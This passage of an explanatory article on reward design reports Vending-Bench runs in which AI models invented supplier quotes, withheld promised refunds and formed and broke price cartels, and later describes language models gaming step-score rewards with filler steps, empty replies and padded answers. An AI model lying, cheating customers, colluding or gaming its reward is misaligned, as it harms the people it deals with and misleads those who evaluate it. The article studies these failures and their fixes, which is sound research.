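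The invented quotes are the clearest case of profitable dishonesty. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. The model then told a different supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had deliberately made up the number.

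A model can also keep more money by withholding refunds. Claude Opus 4.6 sold a customer an expired chocolate bar, agreed to a refund and then didn't pay it. BusinessDay reports that the model later congratulated itself on saving hundreds of dollars this way. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty.

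Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. GPT-5.6 Sol still finished first, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000, according to TechFeed. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had paid all $655 in one game, the refunds would have been less than a tenth of its average balance. Refusing refunds therefore saved little compared with what a model could gain or lose elsewhere in the business.

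Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six games and broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3, the third competitor, broke one. The models could report each other to a management address, but every report got the same automatic reply and led to no action.

A known deadline is one possible reason for breaking an agreement. On the last day, a seller can undercut its partners without worrying about retaliation. If everyone expects that, the agreement is worth less on the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day of the year. The only case with a published sequence of events doesn't fit this pattern well, because GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). Undercutting a cartel can be profitable at any time of year, especially if the others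 are slow to respond.

### Did the better-behaved model score lower because it behaved better?

Claude Opus 4.8 finished with less money than Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs found that poor buying and pricing contributed to the low score. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and paid roughly twice as much for its goods. It also charged too much in the Arena and kept its prices high even after sales stopped. Although Opus 4.8 deceived people less than Opus 4.7, these mistakes make its lower total weak evidence that good behaviour costs money.

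Opus 4.7's invented quotes may explain some of the difference in price, but falling for scams and leaving the machine empty have nothing to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 did much better when it had less room to reason before each action, perhaps because long reasoning filled its memory and made it summarise, and so forget, more often.

Anthropic had also left out a training component on business skills and dealing with adversarial agents, after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty in Opus 4.7. Removing it could have made the model both more honest and easier to cheat, without one causing the other.

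The other models don't show a consistent trade-off either. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance and never lied. Claude Fable 5 lied and started cartels but earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices, but it came last.

### What Vending-Bench can show about final scores

In Vending-Bench, maximising the final balance is an instruction in the prompt, not a reward used to train the model. The results therefore show how models interpret a goal after their training, and differences between models may come from what each company trained them to do. GPT-6 Astra behaved very differently from Grok 4.7 under the same instruction, so the scoring rule can't explain the difference on its own.

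It is also hard to know how the models interpreted their task. Many people consider bluffing acceptable in a game such as Diplomacy, and a model told to do whatever it takes in a simulated business might reasonably treat the task as a similar game. But Diplomacy players have all agreed to a game of deception, while this prompt doesn't explicitly allow lying.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives evidence that some of the misconduct may come from confusion about the task, but not all of it. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a refund because customers were only part of the simulation. But it also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to get it to. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model decided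 what it was willing to do according to how easily someone could detect it.

The results also don't isolate the effect of scoring only the final balance, because Andon Labs introduced the new scoring rule in the same version as dishonest suppliers, late deliveries, refund requests and better planning tools.

Most of the misconduct would also raise the score under other scoring rules. A false quote lowers the cost of goods and a successful cartel raises profit, so both would raise a score based on cash, net worth or average profit per day. Withholding refunds is one exception, because it would bring no gain if the score subtracted unpaid refunds as debts.

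Researchers could test the effect of the scoring rule directly by running the same model in the same simulation with two prompts, one that scores the bank balance and one that scores net worth, including debts. At GPT-6 Sol's cost of $104 per run, twenty runs with each prompt would come to only $4,160. If scoring the final balance causes the end-of-year incentives, models scored on cash should order less near the deadline and refuse more refunds than models scored on net worth. This would still test only the effect of instructions, so researchers would have to train models on each rule to learn what a final score does as a reward.

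### Confusing means with ends

A business owner usually wants money for what it can buy, but a score based on a bank balance makes money itself the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small mistake of this kind can have very bad results.

Their example has three states, which we can illustrate with a charity that buys medicine. Most of the time the charity has no funds, and each such step has a reward of 0 and a 1% chance of bringing in a grant. Holding the grant has a reward of −1, because of the paperwork. The agent can keep holding the grant or spend it on medicine, which has a reward of 100 and leaves the charity without funds again.

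The best policy is to spend every grant. Getting a grant takes 100 steps on average, plus one step to hold it and one to buy the medicine, so the charity earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to get a grant and hold it forever, which averages −1 per step.

Suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of 5 for holding a grant, because grants are useful. Holding one forever then earns 5 per step, while spending each grant on medicine earns 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. The agent therefore keeps the money and never buys any medicine. Any reward above 0.99 per step for holding a grant has this effect, even though each purchase of medicine earns about a hundred times as much.

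Marklund and colleagues define the mistake more generally as mixing the reward of a state with its relative value, which the previous section introduced. A grant has a low reward but a high relative value, because the agent can turn it into medicine on the next step. With the relative value of having no funds set to zero, a mixture of 97% reward and 3% value looks like this:

| State | True reward | Relative value | Mixed reward |
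|---|---|---|---|
| No funds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holding a grant | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Buying medicine | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Holding the grant forever now earns 1.9 per step and spending it earns 1.0, so the agent holds it. In this example, the mistake is harmless when the share of value is below about 2%. But the paper proves that, however small the share is, the mistake produces the worst policy if the final reward is large enough and the agent has to wait long enough for another chance at it.

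The theorem is about an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time. An agent scored only on its cash at the end of the year would also choose not to buy medicine, since buying it would leave the agent with less cash.

This mistake can arise when designers add rewards by hand or when a system learns a reward from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A standard method of reward learning assumes people choose only by the reward they get during the events they are comparing. If they also consider what will happen later, the method can treat a useful step as something they want for its own sake.

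Marklund and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where people compare only single steps from the same state and the system sees unlimited comparisons, the learned reward is the value plus a constant. With longer sequences, it becomes a mixture of reward and value.

They point to an earlier experiment in which researchers used a learned reward to train an agent to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because it received reward for being there. This behavior matches what the theory predicts, though it is only one game.

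The paper's other examples are hypothetical. An AI therapist might keep helping a patient resist a compulsion for one minute and never move on to the longer periods that would cure them, because a cured patient stops coming. Or if people reward a system for preparing to shut down, it could keep preparing in order to collect more reward and never shut down.

A potential-based bonus avoids this problem. The agent gains credit when it obtains the grant and loses all of that credit by the time its funds run out. Keeping the money earns it nothing extra, so spending remains the best policy.

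The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real systems. But they identify two conditions that make the mistake dangerous: the agent can't return often to high-reward states, and it can stay in a useful state whose own reward is well below average.

Money often meets the second condition, because an agent can hold it at every step. Whether it meets the first depends on how quickly the agent can replace what it spends. If the charity had a 50% chance of a new grant on each step without funds, a full cycle would take only four steps on average. Spending the grant would then earn about 26 per step, even with the mistaken reward of 5 for holding it, so the agent would buy the medicine.

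## Replacing the sum, and step scores in language-model training

Most of the objectives so far add rewards up, with or without a discount. A designer can instead combine the same rewards by taking their maximum, minimum or mean. The maximum suits a company searching for a new drug, which cares about the best compound it finds, not the total quality of everything it tested. When data passes through a chain of network links, the minimum is a better fit because the slowest link limits the speed.

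Without discounting, the maximum and minimum give these returns in the slot example:

| Reward | Rule | Build once and keep | Build, dismantle, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross flow | Maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Gross flow | Minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Level | Maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Level | Minimum | 1 | 0 |

Under the maximum, the agent earns nothing extra by undoing and redoing the work, but it also earns nothing extra by keeping the unit. Only the minimum of the level reward favours keeping it, and that incentive disappears if the first unit takes two steps to build. The stock is then zero after the first step whatever the agent does, so every policy has a minimum of 0 and the agent has no reason to build.

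### Computing other rules one reward at a time

A discounted sum splits into the next reward and everything after it:

sum of (r₁, r₂, r₃, …) = r₁ + γ × sum of (r₂, r₃, …)

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on this split to estimate values. Tang and colleagues show that many other rules split in a similar way. For each rule, the table lists the numbers an algorithm must track and how it updates them when it works backwards and adds an earlier reward r.

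| Rule | Numbers tracked | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Sum s | r + γs |
| Discounted maximum | Maximum m | The larger of r and γm |
| Discounted minimum | Minimum m | The smaller of r and γm |
| Mean | Count n and sum s | n + 1 and s + r, then divide the sum by the count |

The method doesn't cover the median, because no fixed set of running figures is enough to compute it exactly.

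Discounting can also have odd effects on a minimum. At γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1 have a discounted minimum of 0.81, because the last one is discounted the most. An agent that earns the same positive reward at every step therefore gets a lower score the longer it continues.

### When the agent needs a memory

An agent that maximises something other than a sum may need to keep track of its past rewards, like an agent with a target. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a two-step task in which the return is the smaller of two rewards. In one version, the first reward is 1 or −1 by chance. The agent then chooses between a safe action that gives 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with 90% probability and −2 otherwise.

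| First reward | Expected minimum if it gambles | Minimum if it plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.1 | −1 |

The agent should gamble after a 1 and play safe after a −1, so it has to remember the first reward.

An agent that maximizes its mean reward may need to remember past rewards even in a deterministic environment. Suppose it can finish in one more step with a reward of 4, or in three more steps with a reward of 5 each. If it has already received a single reward of 10, finishing now gives a mean of 7 and continuing gives 6.25. If that earlier reward was 0, the means are 2 and 3.75, so continuing is better. An agent that considered only future rewards would compare a mean of 4 with a mean of 5 and always continue.

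Nägele and colleagues add the necessary running figure to the state and reward the agent for each change in the objective. For a maximum, the agent gets a reward only when it beats its record, equal to the difference. Raw rewards of 3, 1 and 5 become 3, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum, 5. For a minimum, they become 3, −2 and 0, which add up to 1. Because the changes add up to the objective's final value, any standard algorithm can maximise the objective by maximising their sum. Tang and colleagues leave the state as it is, which is simpler, but an agent without the extra figure can't follow a policy that depends on it.

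Maximising the best result also makes gambling attractive. Suppose a laboratory has ten trials, and each can either give a certain result of 4 or a 10% chance of 30 and otherwise 0. The gamble averages 3 per trial, so an agent maximising the sum would avoid it. But the expected best result from ten gambles is 30 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 19.5, compared with 4 from ten safe trials. According to Tang and colleagues, an early method for maximising the peak averaged each reward before taking the maximum. An agent using that method would compare 3 with 4 here and choose the safe trials.

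### How agents behaved under different rules

Tang and colleagues tested their method in a small grid, where each step carried a penalty that varied by location and reaching the goal earned a reward. Under the discounted maximum, the agent ignored the penalties and took a short path. Under the minimum, it avoided the squares with the largest penalties, and under the mean, it looked for the highest reward per step.

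They also trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft under five rules, with four random seeds each:

| Rule | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Descended smoothly and used little fuel |
| Discounted maximum | Fired its engines hard, flew erratically and risked hard landings |
| Minimum | Descended cautiously, without sudden changes in thrust |
| Discounted sum plus discounted maximum | Flew much as under the sum, but slightly more aggressively |
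| Discounted sum minus variance | Stayed in the air and didn't land |

The last rule led the agent to hover, though it sounds like a reasonable way to encourage steady flying. A good landing earns a large reward and a crash a large penalty, and either one increases the variance, so the agent avoided both.

Nägele and colleagues used the same spacecraft to study a goal that a sum expresses badly, landing without ever going too fast. They penalized one group of agents for the highest speed of the whole flight, and another at every step for the square of the current speed. Across a range of penalty sizes, the first group got a better trade-off between landing reward and top speed.

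The evidence from finance is weaker. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the mean return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Both teams trained agents to divide money among 11 sectors of the American stock market between 2006 and 2021, and compared maximising the exact ratio with an older approximation that rewards each step. In Nägele and colleagues' experiments, the exact objective raised the ratio from 10.5 to 13.3 in the training years, but in later years the two objectives scored 0.51 and 0.53. Tang and colleagues got 1.12 with their own method, 0.48 with Nägele and colleagues' and 0.29 with the approximation, but the standard deviations over five seeds were between 0.79 and 1.22. Neither experiment clearly shows that maximising the exact ratio helped the agents invest better beyond the training years.

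### Which goals a sum can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A sum can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

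- **Completeness.** For any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than a coin flip between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

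The factor in the last condition is the discount for that step, so "sum" here covers plain sums, discounted sums and average rewards.

A maximum violates the last condition. Suppose we add a step with a reward of 10 to the start of two histories. If their peaks were 5 and 3, both become 10 and the preference between them disappears. If their peaks were 20 and 3, they become 20 and 10, so the gap shrinks from 17 to 10, and no single factor can account for both changes.

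Limits on an average break independence. Suppose a factory should produce as much as possible with expected emissions of at most 10:

| Plan | Expected output | Expected emissions | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| B | 9 | 16 | No |
| Coin flip between A and closing | 2.5 | 4 | Yes |
| Coin flip between B and closing | 4.5 | 8 | Yes |

Preferences violate independence if A is better than B but mixing each with the same alternative reverses the order. Thornley's agents violate completeness because they have no preference between lives of different lengths.

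Some of these goals are easy to express as rewards for each step. If preferences meet the first four conditions, a designer can score each whole history and reward every step for the change in that score, as Nägele and colleagues do. The reward may then depend on everything that has happened so far, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. For a maximum, the agent only needs to remember one extra number, the highest value so far. The factory's limit is harder because the first four conditions rule it out.

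### Scoring each step of a solution

Designers of language models who score reasoning step by step have to choose a rule for combining the scores. The scores usually come from a process reward model, a second model trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. Suppose it scores the steps of one solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the steps of another 0.8 and 0.8.

| Rule | Four steps, one bad | Two decent steps |
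|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The first solution has the higher sum even though its last step is probably wrong, while the second has the higher mean and minimum. Padding can still raise the mean, but not the minimum. If the first solution had seven steps at 0.9 instead of three, its mean would be higher than the second's.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed early on what summing step scores does in practice. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on maths problems, with a reward for a correct final answer plus the sum of the step scores. The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. In one example, asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps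 such as "Solve", which scored 0.93, and later "Step nothing", which scored 0.13, and collected a total of 146. Under their training settings, a correct answer earned 5, far less than the filler.

This is a gross-flow reward, since every step with a positive score adds to the total and nothing takes that credit away. The labels in the scoring model's training data may have made the problem worse, because they counted a step as correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. An empty remark can pass that test, because it doesn't prevent a later step from solving the problem.

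### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces anything positive with zero:

reward for step k = min(scoreₖ − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.8, the four-step solution gets 0, 0, 0 and −0.6, while the two-step solution gets 0 and 0. Extra steps can no longer raise the total, and weak ones lower it.

Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing, because the check of the final answer already covers it. With K steps, the rewards add up to

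(score₁ − score₂) + (score₂ − score₃) + … + score₍K−1₎ = score₁

Every score after the first cancels, so the total can't exceed 1 however many steps the model writes. The same happens if the sum starts at a later step, so each step's credit depends on its own score and not on how many steps follow.

However, Delta doesn't correct the ranking in the example. The four-step solution gets a total of 0.9 and the two-step solution 0.8, and the bad last step has no effect. The reward for a correct answer has to make up the difference. Delta looks similar to potential-based shaping but isn't a form of it, because the total in shaping depends on a starting state that the agent can't change. With Delta, the model writes the first step itself and can gain by making it look good.

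The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the model always picks its most likely next token. All the trained models also received the reward for correct answers.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Plus summed step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Plus normalised step scores, after two passes | 29.7% |
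| Plus normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.4% |
| Plus Clip | 30.3% |
| Plus Delta | 30.7% |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Summing the scores hurts far more than the repaired scores help. Clip and Delta together improved on training with correct answers alone by less than one percentage point. The gain is probably real, since Gao and colleagues found improvements on nearly every measure across six models, but it is small given the work of training a second model.

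They also tested two more familiar remedies, a fixed penalty per step and division by length, on solutions they had deliberately padded. With either remedy, padded solutions could still score higher than the originals. For example, if each filler step scores 0.2, a penalty of 0.1 per step still leaves a net gain of 0.1 for each filler step added.

### Using the lowest score

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum with a minimum. They had noticed that people who use step scores to pick the best of several finished solutions usually compare each solution's lowest score, while training added the scores up. Their method, PURE, gives each step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the worst score. Later steps get zero, since they can't have caused the low score.

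In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation of the minimum, which multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T) and adds the results. At T = 0.1, PURE's setting, the scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a total of about 0.202, close to the minimum of 0.2. A designer can therefore transform the scores and leave the rest of the training code unchanged.

One solution from their training runs had three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of them wrong. Summing gave the first planning step a credit of 2.54 and the first wrong step −1.07, so training would have made the model plan more and calculate less. Taking the minimum gave every step a slightly negative credit, and the first wrong step had the lowest, at −0.32.

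Cheng and colleagues trained their scoring model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong. They then trained three versions of each of three Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems. The first version learned only from step scores, the second only from checked answers, and the third from step scores plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each training run.

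| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Checked answers only | Step scores and 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

With step scores, the models reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps as with checked answers alone. Nearly all of the lead in the 53.3% result comes from one benchmark, AMC23. Without it, the three trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B average between 45.3% and 46.0%.

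Summing the same scores made training collapse at step 25, with or without the checked answers. By step 80, average accuracy had dropped to around 30%, well below the original model's. Cheng and colleagues compared the minimum only with a plain sum, so we can't tell from their results whether the minimum beats Clip or Delta.

They describe three ways in which models exploited the step scores:

- **Thinking without solving.** Summing favoured this because planning steps scored well. One model listed seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression and never put in the numbers.
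- **Writing a single step.** This happened when they subtracted an average score at every step to reduce noise. Solutions with more steps lost more, so the model stopped using the blank lines that separated steps and wrote one enormous step. Subtracting the average per token fixed this.
- **Writing no steps.** The model replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or left the answer empty. The scoring model reads from left to right, so it judged the polite opening without knowing that nothing would follow.

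Using the minimum prevented the first failure but not the last. When the models learned only from step scores, every run eventually ended in empty or irrelevant replies, in one case at training step 270. The minimum may encourage short replies, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this collapse, since an empty reply never contains the right answer.

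Even checking the answers wasn't always enough. In one run with checked answers and doubled step scores, Qwen2.5-7B began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. Counting obviously repetitive solutions as wrong didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

### Averaging over length

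A model can also learn to write too much when it receives only one reward for the whole answer. In GRPO, a popular training method, the model writes several answers to each question. Answers that score above the group's average get a positive credit, called an advantage, and the rest get a negative one. GRPO then divides each answer's credit by the number of tokens in the answer.

| Answer | Advantage | Length in tokens | Credit per token |
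|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | +1 | 100 | +0.01 |
| Long and right | +1 | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Short and wrong | −1 | 100 | −0.01 |
| Long and wrong | −1 | 1,000 | −0.001 |

Training therefore favours shorter answers when they are correct and longer answers when they are wrong. A model that can't solve a problem gets a smaller penalty per token if its answer is longer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and argued that it had misled researchers, who had taken the growing length of answers during training as a sign that models were learning to reason more deeply. Liu and colleagues accept that some of the growth may be useful, but attribute part of it to the division. They found the same division in five widely used open-source programs for PPO, an older method whose formula doesn't contain it.

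The corrected method, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum length allowed, instead of the answer's actual length. With a constant of 1,000, every token in a wrong answer gets −0.001, whether the answer is long or short. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the spread of rewards within a group, which had given extra weight to questions that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

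In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers got longer at first under both methods as the model improved. Under GRPO they kept getting longer even when progress slowed, while under Dr. GRPO they levelled off. On five benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy didn't suffer. The test changed both divisions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, although only that division would be expected to lengthen wrong answers specifically.

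Other work partly supports this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer answers when it used both right and wrong examples than when it used only right ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones when GRPO trained a small Qwen3 model, but hard problems might lead to long wrong answers under any method. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance, but a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that works with the probability of whole answers. It also points out that the direction of the bias depends on accuracy, since a model that is usually right gets pushed towards short answers.

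Removing the division doesn't help if the reward itself depends on length. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a learned score that rated longer answers lower, even among correct answers. Training on this score shortened answers by 35%. With increasingly strong corrections for length, the change in answer length was −4%, +13% and +34%. Answer length shifted according to the score's remaining dependence on length, and the strongest correction overshot.

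### Agents that take many turns

Agents that use apps, browse the web or write code raise the same problems, with turns in place of reasoning steps. If a designer adds up positive scores for each turn, an agent can increase its total by taking needless turns. Ma and colleagues' app-using agents had no such incentive when trained without a discount, because the reward for each turn was the net change in the share of checks that passed.

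Averaging over length can harm agents more. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, studies agents that get only one attempt at each request, because a web page may have changed or a purchase may have gone through. Some recent methods for this setting compare each attempt with attempts at other requests and average over the tokens in each attempt. Schwab proves that these methods can make an agent less likely to succeed.

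In Schwab's example, the agent fails after 100 steps 10% of the time, succeeds in one step 10% of the time, and succeeds in 100 steps 80% of the time. The last two columns show how much an update raises or lowers the agent's preference for each outcome.

| Outcome | Probability | Steps | Ordinary update | Update divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 10% | 100 | −0.090 | −0.0019 |
| Quick success | 10% | 1 | +0.010 | +0.0090 |
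| Slow success | 80% | 100 | +0.080 | −0.0071 |

Dividing by length gives the quick success so much weight that the update lowers the preference for the slow success more than it lowers the preference for failure. The agent had mostly succeeded the slow way, so its overall chance of failure rises. With these probabilities, this happens whenever the slow success takes more than about 33 times as long as the quick one.

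This problem arises only when length varies among the successes or among the failures; a difference in length between the two groups isn't enough. Length often varies this way for agents, since one request may take two turns and another fifty. The harm may be temporary, because in a larger simulation the agent trained with the division did worse at first but later overtook the one trained without it. These are exact calculations for small models of an agent, so they show that the problem can occur, but not how often it does in real training.

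Using the minimum is riskier for agents than for maths solutions, because an agent often has to try a command that fails before it finds one that works. If its turns score 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the minimum is 0.2 whether or not the agent recovered from the mistake, and PURE gives no credit to the turns that fixed it. A reward for the change in the number of completed checks would credit those turns if they got more checks to pass.
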